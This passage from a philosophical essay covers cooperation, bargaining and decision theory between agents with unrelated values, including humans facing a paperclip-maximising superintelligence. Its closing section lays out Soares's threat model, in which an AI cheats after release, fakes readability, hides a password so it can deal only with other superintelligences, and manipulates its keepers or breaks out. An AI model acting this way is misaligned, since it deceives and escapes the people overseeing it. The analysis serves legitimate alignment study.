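That is still an improvement on the original dilemma, where mutual cooperation isn't stable. For humans facing a paperclip maximiser, r becomes the probability that this particular maximiser has the disposition, and 2/7 is not obviously too much to hope for. The harder requirement is that p be several times q, since humans who have never met a maximiser may be unable to tell an honest one from a fake. If they could never be fooled, q would be zero and a constrained maximiser could never do worse than a straightforward one, which is also true of FairBot against DefectBot.

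### Whether a useful disposition makes the act rational

Suppose the condition holds and a player has become a constrained maximiser. The partner has recognised this and will cooperate. Why shouldn't the player defect now?

Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, from 1983, raises the same question with only one agent's choice. A billionaire offers someone a million dollars for intending, at midnight tonight, to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness and no lasting harm. The billionaire will pay tomorrow morning, and the money doesn't depend on drinking. Kavka thought the money was much harder to get than it looks, because a rational person knows that by the afternoon there will be no reason to drink, and it is hard to intend to do something you expect to have no reason to do.

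Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, accepts that it can be rational to acquire a disposition but thinks it may still be irrational to act on it. He imagines being stuck on an island with someone who keeps threatening to set off a bomb unless Parfit obeys. Each can read the other's dispositions, so Parfit's best protection is to become someone who ignores threats, and he does. Then, in a careless moment, the other person threatens to blow them both up unless Parfit hands over a coconut.

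Gauthier at first accepted that it would be rational to refuse and die. He later said that people needn't stick to a disposition once they know that acquiring it made their lives worse. So Parfit adds that the disposition had saved his life earlier, and was therefore still worth acquiring, and that a rescue party has just landed. Surely he should give up the coconut. Gauthier could agree if he said that acting on a disposition is rational only while having it is beneficial. But then his defence of keeping agreements fails, because a trustworthy disposition benefits an agent only while the partner is deciding whether to trust them. After that, the agent would do better to lose the disposition for just long enough to defect.

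In another of Parfit's cases, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. The robber sees him take it, realises that threats are now useless and prepares to leave. While insane, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. It was sensible to take the drug but not to burn the manuscripts, even though the burning resulted from a disposition that was well worth having. Gauthier had argued that nobody can consistently accept a policy and reject the acts it requires. Parfit answers that the man's insanity protects him, and that the burning is only a side effect.

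Gauthier gave a more careful reply in a 1994 article, "Assure and Threaten". On MacIntosh's (2022) reading, carrying out an intention is irrational when the person expects to end up worse off than if they had never formed it, and so forming such an intention is irrational too. It is therefore irrational to carry out a threat that has failed, since the person would have done better never to have made it. The position allows someone to drink the toxin, because a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither. It also allows a player to cooperate with a partner who has recognised them, because the player gets 2 and would have got only 1 without the intention.

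That seems the right way to distinguish promises from failed threats. But it doesn't answer a player who asks why the comparison should be with 1, which is no longer possible, rather than with 3, which still is. Parfit similarly asks why the fact that a disposition once saved his life should be a reason to do something harmful now.

This repeats the dispute about Newcomb's problem, with Parfit on the causal theorist's side. I think FDT defends Gauthier's cooperator better than his own principle does, because it doesn't imply that every act produced by a useful disposition is rational. The robber leaves because he saw the man take a drug, and would leave even if the man burned nothing. A partner who predicts the player's choice does respond to that choice, in the sense that matters to followers of FDT, so they can cooperate without also having to burn their manuscripts. Parfit's objection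 still stands for anyone who judges an act only by what it causes.

### Frank's case for emotion

People usually keep their word because they would feel terrible if they broke it, not because they have compared dispositions. In *Passions within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank argued that such feelings help people get what they want by making them trustworthy in situations where a clever egoist couldn't be.

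Suppose that betraying a cooperator makes someone feel guilty enough to cancel out 1.5 units of payoff. Against a cooperator, they now get 2 by cooperating and 1.5 (3 − 1.5) by defecting. When the time comes, they want to cooperate more than they want to defect, so they don't have to resist temptation on principle. Parfit's objection doesn't apply to them, because cooperating is rational by the ordinary standard, given how they feel.

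Guilt would be useless for attracting partners if anybody could fake it. Frank argues that most people can't fully control how emotions affect their face, voice and posture. A liar can say the right words but may not be able to blush, or to move the small muscles that move involuntarily in someone sincere. In Gauthier's terms, the emotions that make people cooperate also raise p and keep q low.

An agent that cooperates only because it has calculated that cooperating is in its interest will always have a reason to look for an exception. Its partner knows that, and has to worry about whether it has found one. A person who would hate to cheat isn't looking for exceptions, so their partner has less reason to worry. This is the strongest case for thinking that cooperation needs something like sympathy.

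Frank expected some cheats to remain. If checking people takes effort, nobody will bother when nearly everyone is honest, and cheats will do well. Suppose that in the running game a perfectly reliable check lowers the checker's payoff by 0.2, and that honest people make up a share t of the population. An honest person who trusts everyone gets 2t on average, while one who checks first and defects against cheats gets 1 + t − 0.2. Checking is better when t is below 0.8, and cheats then get only 1, which is less than honest people get as long as t is above 0.2. When t is above 0.8, checking isn't worthwhile, and cheats get 3 from every honest partner. The population should therefore settle at about 80% honest people and 20% cheats.

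However, Frank's emotions go beyond sympathy to include guilt, shame and anger, some of which have little to do with wanting the other person to be well off. This matters in the running game because guilt about betraying a cooperator makes people treat cooperators and defectors differently, which w alone can't do, and this gives defectors a reason to reform.

### Whether an alien mind needs feelings

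A paperclip maximiser wouldn't feel guilt and probably wouldn't have a face, and humans would be foolish to trust any face it did display. People learned to read faces from other people, whose expressions are tied to their feelings. A maximiser that had studied humans could produce a convincing smile whatever it was planning. Honest and dishonest maximisers would therefore look the same, and p would equal q. Gauthier's condition would then fail, because it requires p to be more than twice q even if every maximiser is honest.

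In Frank's theory, emotion makes a person want to cooperate even when cheating would benefit them, and it lets others see that they want to. Could anything other than emotion do both?

Wanting to cooperate is the easier part. A maximiser could rewrite itself to count betraying a cooperator as a loss of 1.5 paperclips, the same as for the guilty human. It would then cooperate with partners it expected to cooperate and defect against the others, while feeling nothing and still giving no weight to human lives. If humans could see the change and would respond to it, even a maximiser that followed CDT would have a reason to make it, because it would end up with two real paperclips instead of one.

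But a machine that can install such a penalty may also be able to remove it as soon as the humans have looked. People can't remove guilt, at least not quickly, which is a large part of what makes guilt trustworthy. A maximiser would have to show that it couldn't change itself back before the game was over. Emotions therefore have an advantage over deliberate redesign because they are hard to control, but a lock on the maximiser's code would have the same advantage.

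An agent doesn't need feelings to be readable either. Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, describe two firms that are each deciding whether to sue the other. Suing brings a small reward, and being sued is very costly. Each firm is partly readable because it has to discuss its decision with its board, and the decision may leak. Suppose the reward is 1, the penalty is 20, and there is a 10% chance that a plan to sue leaks and provokes a suit in return. Suing then gains 1 but risks an expected loss of 2, so neither firm sues.

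Halpern and Pass call such players translucent. If a player may believe that their partner would react in this way, an act is irrational under every belief only if its best result is worse than the worst result of some alternative. In the running game, the best result of cooperating is 2 and the worst result of defecting is 1, so cooperating can be rational. Defecting can be rational too. Which act is rational depends on what the player believes about leaks, and Halpern and Pass don't require those beliefs to be true.

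Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, give a condition. Suppose a player intends to cooperate and thinks that the partner will cooperate with probability β. If the player switches to defecting, the partner notices with probability α and defects too. In the running game, cooperating is worth 2β and switching is worth 1 + 2(1 − α)β, so cooperating is better if:

αβ > 1/2

If α is 0.8 and β is 0.7, for example, cooperating is worth 1.4 and switching is worth 1.28. The partner cooperates with probability β if the player does and (1 − α)β if the player doesn't, so the dependence s is the difference, αβ. The threshold is therefore the same as for correlated choices. A causal theorist can accept the threshold here, because the partner reacts to something it has noticed.

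Frank's player cooperates because the guilt from cheating would hurt. In Capraro and Halpern's model, guilt does not change the payoffs, and a player may cooperate only because the guilt would show. The model also suggests why a selfish partner might cooperate, since the partner may reveal their own plans too. If each player is sure that the other intends to cooperate, a better than even chance of noticing a change of plan is enough for them to cooperate.

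A leak about one side's disposition matters only if the other side notices it before acting, because each side in the paperclip story acts only once. People may also be wrong about how easily others can read them. Capraro and Halpern mention research by Thomas Gilovich and colleagues in which liars overestimated how easily others could detect their lies. Such mistakes could make people more cooperative than they have reason to be. A maximiser that knew exactly how much it was revealing would cooperate only if the leaks were real.

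### Respect for agents who want something else

Humans might also cooperate with a maximiser because they think it wrong to treat another agent as an obstacle, however pointless its goals. In *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), Carlsmith complains that discussions of paperclip maximisers, nicknamed "Clippy", tend to overlook this. These discussions often leave the impression that humans are just like the maximiser except that they want to fill the universe with something better.

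Carlsmith thinks that humans are, or should be, nicer than that. If aliens don't want to die, that in itself is some reason not to kill them, even if one dislikes what they do with their lives. He imagines a group of people who obey the law, treat their neighbours well and spend all their spare money on paperclips. A liberal society would leave them alone, as it does people who collect stamps or listen to noise music. He also thinks that someone who woke up in a peaceful civilisation of paperclip makers, where nobody suffered but nobody was very happy, would probably be right to leave most of it as it was, even if they had the power to turn the factories over to something more fun.

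Part of this is sympathy in the sense of w. Carlsmith describes niceness as giving other agents' preferences some intrinsic weight, and he favours helping them on their own terms when doing so requires little sacrifice. He rejects the extreme version, which would give everybody's preferences equal standing, partly because some agents are sadists. A modest weight of this kind wouldn't make cooperation the better choice for humans in Yudkowsky's dilemma, because they would have to value a paperclip at more than 500 million lives.

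The rest of what Carlsmith describes works differently. People can follow a rule against taking others' things without knowing how much those things are worth, so the rule needs no exchange rate between lives and paperclips. In this respect it resembles Sen's commitment. The rule may also cover agents that feel nothing, though it is hard to see how anyone could sympathise with them. Carlsmith is open to extending tolerance to agents that aren't conscious, partly because norms of this kind developed to let different agents live together, and an agent doesn't have to be conscious to be worth cooperating with.

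Respect differs somewhat from calculation, though the two have a common history. Carlsmith points out that free and tolerant societies attract talented people and waste less on fighting, and that these advantages help explain why people came to value tolerance for its own sake. Someone who values it that way doesn't check each time whether it benefits them. As with Frank's emotions, not checking may be part of why tolerance is beneficial.

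How far respect for the other agent requires humans to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma depends on what defecting does to that agent. Carlsmith distinguishes between defending oneself against an aggressor, competing for things that nobody owns, and becoming an aggressor oneself. Seizing the maximiser's existing paperclips would be aggression. Seizing more of a substance that neither side owned before looks more like competition, which he thinks is compatible with respect. But neither side could have made the substance alone, and seizing it destroys some of what the other helped to make. The norms he describes don't settle who has a claim to it, and he admits that questions of ownership quickly get difficult. He also allows people to cross a boundary to prevent serious harm, which would surely include a billion deaths.

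Respect of this kind is usually conditional. A liberal leaves others alone and expects the same in return, and Carlsmith accepts that a tolerant society may need force against those who won't reciprocate. In the running game, a person who thinks this way could behave exactly like a constrained maximiser. The maximiser wouldn't have to share the attitude or understand why anyone holds it. It would only have to predict that humans will cooperate if it cooperates and defect if it doesn't. Yudkowsky thinks that niceness is peculiar to humans, or at least to evolved creatures, and won't appear in AIs by default. If so, the humans could cooperate out of respect and the maximiser to get a second paperclip, but the humans would still need some way to tell that it wouldn't defect to get a third.

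## How agents with unrelated values would divide the gains

Mutual cooperation is the only one of the running game's four outcomes that is better for both players than mutual defection, so players who want to cooperate know what to do. Real dealings are rarely this simple, because several outcomes may be better for both sides than no cooperation, and each side may prefer a different one. Agents who can't talk to each other then have to work out separately what would count as cooperating.

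Oesterheld, in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), illustrates the problem using three cake lovers who reason alike. They can send each other cake but can't communicate.

| Player | Owns | Utility of a strawberry cake | Utility of a vanilla cake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 strawberry, 1 vanilla | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 vanilla | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 strawberry | 1 | 1 |

If the players all keep their own cake, their utilities are 3, 3 and 1. If player 1 ends up with one strawberry cake and two vanilla, player 2 with one strawberry and player 3 with two vanilla, their utilities are 5, 4 and 2. Since the players can cut the cakes, infinitely many other divisions are also better for everyone. A player who is certain the others reason the same way still doesn't know what to send.

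### Why the utilities can't simply be added

The players might aim for the highest total utility. All the strawberry cake would then go to player 2 and all the vanilla to player 1, giving each a utility of 8. Player 3 would get nothing and would have done better to stay out. Multiplying player 3's utilities by ten would not change what player 3 wants, but the highest total would then come from giving player 3 all six cakes. Maximizing the total therefore requires first choosing an exchange rate between the players' utilities, as it would with lives and paperclips.

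A theorem that goes back to the economist John Harsanyi shows that if a compromise never goes against what all the parties prefer, it must maximise some weighted sum of their utilities. The parties can therefore hardly avoid deciding how much weight each of them gets. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, and even allows one party to have all the weight.

One convention scales each agent's utilities so that its worst outcome is 0 and its best is 1, then adds them. Oesterheld objects that this can leave some agents worse off than they would be without a compromise. If a millionaire and a beggar had equal weight, the millionaire would spend half a fortune on the beggar's wishes and get little in return.

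Another convention is to rescale the utilities so that everyone's vary by the same amount. Johannes Treutlein's *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* gives a counterexample in which one player can give the other 3 units by giving up 1, and the other has nothing useful to give back. Both players' utilities already vary equally across the four possible outcomes, so under this convention the first player should make the gift, and loses 1 by doing so. A sympathetic giver might not mind, but an agent that joins a compromise only for its own gain has no reason to join this one.

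### The Nash bargaining solution

In 1950 John Nash proposed a rule that needs no exchange rate. It starts from the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they don't agree, and picks the outcome that maximises the product of their gains. If two agents would get d₁ and d₂ without an agreement, it maximises:

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

Multiplying one agent's utilities by ten multiplies every product of the agents' gains by ten, so the same outcome still has the highest product. In the running game, with mutual defection as the disagreement point, mutual cooperation has a product of 1, and no lottery over the outcomes has a higher one.

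With three players, the rule multiplies all three gains. It gives player 1 about 2.42 vanilla cakes, player 2 about 1.67 strawberry cakes and player 3 the rest. Their utilities are 4.83, 6.67 and 1.92. The product of their gains is about 6.2, compared with 2 for the division described earlier.

Nash's rule is the only one that meets four conditions. It leaves no possible gain unused, ignores the scale of each agent's utilities, treats agents in identical positions identically, and selects the same outcome if options it didn't select are removed. In a model of haggling where the parties take turns making offers and talks may break down after any refusal, the deal they reach approaches Nash's as the risk of a breakdown shrinks. Treutlein therefore thinks that agents who can't communicate might each settle on this rule, expecting others to find it too.

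They would also have to agree on the disagreement point. Suppose one player in the running game has a third act, which gives that player 0 and leaves a defecting partner with −5. (This is one of Treutlein's examples with 2 subtracted from every payoff.) If the players treat this threat as what happens without an agreement, the Nash solution gives the threatener 2.75 and the partner 0.5, instead of 2 each. The partner then gets less than the 1 it would have got from mutual defection. Treutlein thinks rational agents should probably refuse to give in to such coercion, but two agents may disagree about which acts are threats and which are normal refusals.

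### Skewed payoffs

Readers of Yudkowsky's paperclip story devised a version in which the two sides have very unequal stakes. Simplified, it consists of two separate prisoner's dilemmas, and the table shows what each side loses:

| | Game over lives | Game over small change |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 billion lives, 2 paperclips | 2 cents, 100 paperclips |
| Both defect | 3 billion lives, 4 paperclips | 4 cents, 200 paperclips |
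| Only the humans defect | No lives, 8 paperclips | No money, 400 paperclips |
| Only the maximiser defects | 5 billion lives, no paperclips | 8 cents, no paperclips |

If both sides cooperate in both games, the humans lose 2 billion lives and 2 cents, and the maximiser loses 102 paperclips. They could instead let whoever has more at stake defect, so that the humans defect in the game over lives and the maximiser defects in the other. The humans would then lose 8 cents in all and the maximiser 8 paperclips. This is better for each side by its own values, because the humans save 2 billion lives for 6 extra cents and the maximiser loses 8 paperclips instead of 102, so neither has to compare lives with paperclips.

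This arrangement is harder to justify if the two sides play only one of the games. In the game over lives, the maximiser would lose 8 paperclips and get nothing in return. It might still accept this loss if it had settled on a policy before learning which game it would play, but by the time it plays, it already knows which game it is in.

Oesterheld describes a similar case with a cake machine. One agent likes strawberry cake twice as much as vanilla, and the other has the opposite taste. Tomorrow each will press either a button that sends one cake to themselves or a button that sends 1.2 cakes to the other agent. The machine makes only one flavour, and they don't yet know which. Suppose each flavour is equally likely, and a cake is worth 2 to the agent who prefers its flavour and 1 to the other. If both always send cake to themselves, each expects 1.5. If both always send it to the other,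 each expects 1.8. If both send it to whoever likes the flavour more, each expects 2.2.

When the machine makes vanilla, the strawberry lover gets nothing by following this last policy and could have had one cake by ignoring it. Oesterheld concludes that agents should commit before they learn such facts. In the cake case they know that the odds are even, but a maximiser in the game over lives has seen only one game, skewed against it. That is little evidence that it was ever equally likely to face the opposite game.

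### Cooperation across a large universe

Oesterheld's main proposal concerns agents who will never meet. He argues that the universe is probably big enough to contain many civilisations that can't affect each other. Some of their members will think about odd decision problems much as some humans do, but want different things. A human who decides to promote other agents' values whenever this requires little sacrifice therefore has evidence that these distant agents are doing the same.

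Suppose someone cares only about reducing suffering and lives where there is hardly any left. They can reduce it slightly further, which is worth 1 by their own values, or create a happy society full of art and science, which is worth 100 by the values of others. Elsewhere, someone who cares only about art lives in a world that is full of it but also full of suffering. If each works on what the other cares about, both get far more of what they want, though neither will ever find out. People now call this evidential cooperation in large worlds, or ECL. It rests on several premises:

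1. The universe contains many agents whose choices depend on similar reasoning.
2. Agents should take into account what their own choices indicate about the choices of others, as EDT does.
3. Some of the similar agents have different values, and care about what happens in places they can't affect.
4. Agents can find out roughly what the others want.
5. They can sometimes provide it at a small cost to their own goals.

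Yudkowsky's maximiser wouldn't qualify, because it wants paperclips only in its own universe, but one that wanted them to exist anywhere would. A follower of CDT rejects the premise about evidence. But *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a collection of replies to objections, mentions an argument by MacAskill and colleagues that someone who gives EDT even a small probability should usually follow it, because much more is at stake if one's choice is evidence about a vast number of others.

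A larger universe lowers the dependence that cooperation requires. Oesterheld imagines twenty players who can each either take $5 or give $2 to every other player. If they all give, each gets $38. Let s again be the dependence between a player's choice and each of the other players' choices. Giving is better on EDT if 38s is more than 5, so s must be above about 0.13, compared with 1/2 in the running game. With a thousand other players, s would only have to be above 0.0025.

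Agents cooperating this way don't need to return favours to those who helped them. Oesterheld argues that they should even help agents who can do nothing for them, because they may benefit from agents they can't help. This differs from FairBot's conditional cooperation.

The premise about knowing what others want is harder to satisfy. Oesterheld hopes for weak evidence from evolutionary psychology and the study of how cultures change. Meanwhile, he suggests rules of thumb, such as not harming a common value system for a small gain and favouring projects that many value systems would welcome. He also quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's suggestion that charities for and against gun control should take some of the money they spend offsetting each other and give it to a cause they both support.

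### When different values create gains

Suppose two agents in separate places have 10 units of resources each. Each agent's utility is the square root of the resources spent on its values in one place plus the square root of those spent on its values in the other. If each agent spends everything on its own values, each gets √10, or about 3.16. If each spends half on the other's values, each gets √5 + √5, or about 4.47.

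The gain comes from diminishing returns. An agent's tenth unit adds only 0.16 to its own utility, but would add 1 to the utility of a partner who has nothing there. If each gives away one unit, both utilities rise to 4, which achieves most of the possible improvement.

This is also a prisoner's dilemma. An agent that keeps everything while its partner splits gets 5.40, and the partner gets 2.24. Splitting lowers an agent's own utility by 0.93, and a partner's split raises it by 2.24, so an agent that follows EDT should split if s is above 0.41. An s of 0.16 is enough for giving away a single unit, so even weakly correlated agents can justify small gifts.

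With linear utility, where every unit is worth 1, the gain disappears. Each agent gets 10 if both keep everything and 10 if both split evenly. Linear agents can gain only if their opportunities differ. If each unit produced a utility of 2 when spent on the partner's values but 1 when spent on the agent's own, both agents could give everything away and get 20 each.

A paperclip maximiser may well have linear utility, but a trade can still benefit both sides if its partner's utility isn't linear. In one of Treutlein's examples, Alice has 10 units and linear utility, and Bob has 5 units and diminishing returns in each place. If Alice is the maximiser and Bob represents the humans, then without a trade the maximiser gets a utility of 10 and the humans get 3.16. In the Nash solution, the maximiser spends 1.85 units on the humans' values and the humans spend 3.15 on paperclips, which raises their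 utilities to 11.31 and 3.84 respectively.

Agents can generally gain from trade when giving the partner one more unit of utility would require them to give up different amounts of their own. If these rates are already the same, no exchange helps both. Unrelated values are better for trade than identical or directly opposed ones. Agents who want exactly the same things have nothing to trade, since each already does what the other would ask, and agents with directly opposed values can't trade because every improvement for one is a loss for the other.

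Oesterheld argues that all the cooperating agents should maximise the same weighted sum, and Treutlein proves that this is necessary for an efficient outcome when the possible trade-offs are smooth. If the two agents in the square-root example each gave their own utility twice the weight of the other's, each would keep 8 units, give away 2 and get 4.24, missing a small part of the gain.

With linear utilities, agents need more than the same weighted sum to decide what to do. In the cake example, the weights that lead to the Nash solution make a slice of vanilla cake count equally whether player 1 or player 3 eats it, so a player who knew only the weights wouldn't know whom to send it to.

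### Whether agents who choose alike want different things

ECL requires agents who are similar enough to make matching choices but different enough to have something to trade. Jim Buhler, in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, doubts that humans can identify such agents. He thinks two agents must follow the same decision theory, have seen similar evidence and have drawn similar conclusions from it, and that even a person's mood might change what they conclude. Agents who meet all these conditions probably have a similar origin, and so probably similar values. Some may meet them and still have different values, just as unrelated species sometimes evolve to look alike, but he thinks nobody can predict what those agents want.

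Buhler wrote this in 2023 and no longer endorses all of it, but he recommends a later argument for the same conclusion, DiGiovanni's *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* (2025). DiGiovanni proposes a model of decision-making in which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't.

Even a moderate tendency of this kind could matter a lot. Treutlein considers a universe with two value systems. Let q be the probability each agent assigns to any other agent having the other value system. The table shows how much both sides gain from the Nash solution, as a percentage of what they would get without it. In the logarithmic case, each agent has a billion units of resources.

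| Chance of the other values (q) | Gain with square-root utility | Gain with logarithmic utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 41% | 93% |
| 1/4 | 5.4% | 30% |
| 1/10 | 0.6% | 9.4% |

If utility is the square root of resources, lowering q makes agents give less to the other value system and expect fewer gifts from it, so the gain falls roughly with the square of q. Treutlein credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing this "double decrease". If utility is logarithmic and resources are vast, even a small share provides most of the utility an agent could hope for, and the gain falls more slowly.

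Defenders of ECL reply that agents don't have to share a detailed plan. In the discussion below *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, they suggest that very different agents might all think of the same simple commitment to benefit the combined values of everyone who makes it. A critic there calls this a huge crux and remains unconvinced. The commitment does seem to come more naturally to agents who already know about ECL than to agents in general, and it doesn't specify how to combine the values.

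### Two ideas of a fair split

In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed an alternative to Nash's rule that gives every agent the same fraction of the largest gain it could have had. In the trade between the maximiser and the humans, the maximiser could have gained at most 5, if all 15 units had gone into paperclips, and the humans could have gained at most 4.47. The rule gives the maximiser 10.96 and the humans 4.02, so the humans would prefer it to Nash's rule and the maximiser would not.

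Suppose each side follows the rule it prefers. The maximiser gives 1.85 units, as Nash's rule requires, and the humans keep 2.02, as the other rule allows. The maximiser gets 11.13 and the humans get 3.93, so both still do much better than they would without trade. Agents can disagree about fairness and lose very little when their gifts are separate and each gift has value on its own.

The disagreement is more dangerous if each side insists on its own rule. Suppose each submits a program that cooperates only if it can prove that its partner will give a fair amount under that rule. The maximiser's program requires 3.15 units, but the humans' program offers only 2.98. Neither side gives anything, and they get 10 and 3.16. A program equilibrium could have supported either split if both programs had been written for it.

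Yudkowsky has suggested a less rigid approach. An agent that thinks a fair deal would give each side 100 could also accept 98 for itself if the partner got only 99, or 96 if the partner got only 98. A partner with a slightly different idea of fairness can then still reach a deal, but no partner gains by pretending to have a different idea, because every concession leaves the partner with less than the fair deal would.

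This works only if both sides adopt a procedure like this. A maximiser that expects humans to give in to a large demand may prefer to make the demand and refuse any such procedure. It also has a reason to commit to a demand before predicting what the humans will insist on, since it might have to back down if it knew. The humans have the same reason to commit early, and if both sides do so, their demands may be incompatible.

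Agents may also disagree about who should be included. In another of Treutlein's examples, three agents get 3 each on their own. Two of them could get 5 each by cooperating, while the third has little to offer anyone. The Nash solution for all three gives the first two 4.33 each and the third 5.67, so the first two would do better to leave the third out. A rule that seems fair to the whole group can fail because some members would rather make a smaller agreement.

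## Whether humans could cooperate once with a superintelligence that does not care about them

People have argued about whether humans could strike a bargain with a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) that wants only paperclips. The main problem is that a fair split is of little use to agents who can't tell whether the other side will keep to it. The argument goes back to a 2009 puzzle about two programmers.

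### Alice and Bob

Wei Dai imagined that Omega, the predictor from Newcomb's problem, asks two skilled people, Alice and Bob, to each write an AI. The AIs face some tests alone, including Newcomb's problem, and then play one prisoner's dilemma against each other. Neither AI can see the other's code. Each person's utility is their own AI's total score.

Dai didn't think it irrational for people to defect in a one-shot dilemma. If Alice and Bob would defect when playing in person, they should want their AIs to defect too. But they also want their AIs to take one box in Newcomb's problem, which is a reason to have them follow timeless decision theory, the forerunner of FDT. Two AIs that both follow it, and know this, will apparently cooperate. Such an AI would defect only if it believed that the other followed a different theory, which would be false, or that their decisions were independent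 even though they followed the same theory, which Dai couldn't see how to make true. Alice would therefore want to add an exception for this game, and Dai thought that a good decision theory shouldn't need exceptions.

He tried an alternative in which the AI does whatever its creator would have wanted. It works out the complete table of responses that the creator would have written with unlimited time, using the creator's own decision theory, then follows that table. If Alice follows CDT, her AI takes one box when a predictor examines it after she has written it, but defects against an AI that can't see its code.

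Yudkowsky replied that Dai was contradicting himself. Dai had applied one argument to both programmers, concluded that both would defect, and then called their decisions independent. Yudkowsky agreed that neither decision causes the other, but said that logically they are "extremely dependent". He also denied that the AI needed an exception. Timeless decision theory recommends cooperating only if doing so makes the partner's cooperation sufficiently more likely, given the payoffs. If Alice's choice is independent of Bob's, her AI can work that out and defect.

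Dai answered with a story about a programmer who secretly disagrees with Yudkowsky's reasoning. Everyone else accepts it and builds AIs that cooperate. The programmer pretends to agree but builds an AI that defects, and the AI then alters his memory so that no evidence remains. It beats every other AI. Dai asked why the programmer should change his mind when he could win by defecting.

The answer depends on the probability f that Bob's decision follows the same reasoning as Alice's and so goes the same way. Alice should build a cooperator for the running game only if f is above 1/2, as with superrational partners. The chance that Bob builds a cooperator for some other reason makes no difference, because it doesn't depend on what she does. Yudkowsky thought that people who reason carefully about the problem form a large group whose choices are correlated. Dai thought that such people might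 be rare, in which case they would do better to defect. Neither had an estimate of f.

In a second puzzle, Dai showed how the lone defector could win even when the other players can read its code. Omega has two AIs that follow timeless decision theory, one wanting paperclips and the other staples. You submit a third, and Omega's AIs read its code. Omega then picks two of the three at random to play, without telling them whom they face. Mutual cooperation pays 5, mutual defection 1, defecting alone 6 and cooperating alone 0. If your AI follows CDT, it will defect, but each of Omega's AIs still has an even chance of facing the other. Cooperating is therefore worth 2.5 to them and defecting is worth 1, so they cooperate, and your AI gets 6 if it is picked. If you had submitted an AI that follows timeless decision theory, it would have got 5.

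With the running game's payoffs, cooperating and defecting would both be worth 1 to Omega's AIs. If Omega had three AIs instead of two, each would meet another of Omega's AIs two times in three. Cooperating would then be worth 4/3, and your defector could get 3 instead of 2.

Yudkowsky suggested that Omega's AIs might defect against everybody whenever someone submits an AI that follows CDT, so that nobody would have a reason to submit one. But this depends on which side settles its policy first, and he called that an open problem.

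### Convergence without proof

Dai's deeper objection was that two AIs from different planets couldn't expect to cooperate unless each could prove what its code was. Dai thought it wasn't enough to assume that any sufficiently intelligent agent would arrive at the same decision theory. Suppose an AI follows CDT and expects to meet a stranger. If it can't show that it has adopted a more cooperative theory, the stranger will treat it the same whether or not it does, so it has no reason to change.

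Yudkowsky accepted this for an agent that starts with CDT. Such an agent would change only how it treats partners who inspect it after the change. But he pointed out that humans don't start with CDT, since most feel some pull towards taking one box when the stakes are high. He also argued that Dai was already guessing at the strangers' code by predicting that they would defect. If the first three meetings between alien AIs had ended in mutual cooperation, Dai would expect the same from the fourth.

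That seems right, but it shows only that there is some dependence between strangers, and the running game requires s to be above 1/2. Dai doubted that evolution would produce many creatures who build AIs of Yudkowsky's kind, and concluded that such an AI should probably defect against an AI of unknown alien origin. If he was right about how few there would be, Yudkowsky's theory also recommends defecting. By the end, they disagreed more about which situation an AI would be in than about what it should do in a given situation.

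### Soares's argument

Alice and Bob are equals. In the 2022 essay in which he introduced Omicron, Nate Soares considered a much less equal pair, humans and a superintelligence that they have built and might release. He was responding to a suggestion that a paperclip maximiser might leave humanity a few stars or galaxies on game-theoretic grounds. His argument can be set out as follows:

1. An agent that follows FDT or one of its relatives cooperates only if that gets it more of what it wants.
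2. Humans have one thing to offer a paperclip maximiser, which is to release it, and they must do so before it decides whether to share anything.
3. Sharing therefore gets it more paperclips only if humans would have refused to release it had it been going to cheat.
4. Humans can't tell a maximiser that would share from one that would cheat.
5. So the maximiser gets more paperclips by keeping everything.

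To illustrate the first premise, Soares describes a prisoner's dilemma against a rock with "cooperate" written on it. An agent that follows FDT defects, because the rock will "cooperate" anyway. He grants that the agent would cooperate with rocks if only a tenth of its possible partners were such rocks and the rest cooperated only with agents that cooperate with rocks. But he doesn't believe the universe contains many partners that reward cooperating with rocks. He thinks people who release an AI without understanding it are in the position of the rock.

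The third and fourth premises can be made more exact. Let g₁ be the probability that humans release the AI if it would share, and g₀ the probability that they release it if it would cheat. Suppose that it gets nothing unless they release it, and that the bargain gives humans a share x of everything it could go on to control. For an AI that follows FDT, keeping the bargain is better if:

(1 − x) × g₁ > g₀

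If humans want half, they must be more than twice as likely to release an honest AI as a cheat. With g₁ at 0.9 and g₀ at 0.3, keeping the bargain is worth 0.45 and cheating is worth 0.3. With g₁ at 0.6 and g₀ at 0.5, keeping it is worth 0.3 and cheating is worth 0.5. (An AI that follows CDT cheats in both cases, because by then it has already left the box.)

Soares thinks that g₁ and g₀ would be nearly equal in practice. He imagines someone who looks over the code, doesn't fully understand it, and guesses that there is a 50% chance of getting half the universe. A quarter of the universe on average sounds better than the alternatives, so they release the AI. But they would have released many treacherous AIs on the same grounds. An honest AI has a strong incentive to make itself readable, but humans would have to distinguish it from a dishonest one, which has an even stronger incentive to look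 readable.

Soares also imagines an AI with a password hidden in an obscure part of its mind. It cooperates only with partners who understand it well enough to find the password, so it can trade with other superintelligences and still cheat humans. He adds that a superintelligence probably wouldn't wait for anyone's judgement, because it could manipulate its keepers or break out.

Humans who could recognise an honest AI would still have to see how much it was offering and refuse if that was too little. If rival companies were close behind with similar AIs, the next of those AIs could ask the maximiser for less than the humans wanted, and the maximiser could deal with that AI instead. Humans would also have to specify what they wanted done with their share. Soares imagines asking for diamonds and finding that "four carbon atoms bound in a tetrahedral pattern" leaves far too much open for a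 mind that doesn't think in English, and a good future would be harder to specify than diamonds.

He concludes that people who could overcome all this wouldn't need the bargain. If they could verify that an AI would do something good for them in return for being released, they could probably build one that would do it for nothing. This is a guess about the relative difficulty of two engineering problems, and some readers weren't convinced. One thought that checking that a piece of code would do good things might be easier than writing it.

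### Whether Yudkowsky had changed his mind

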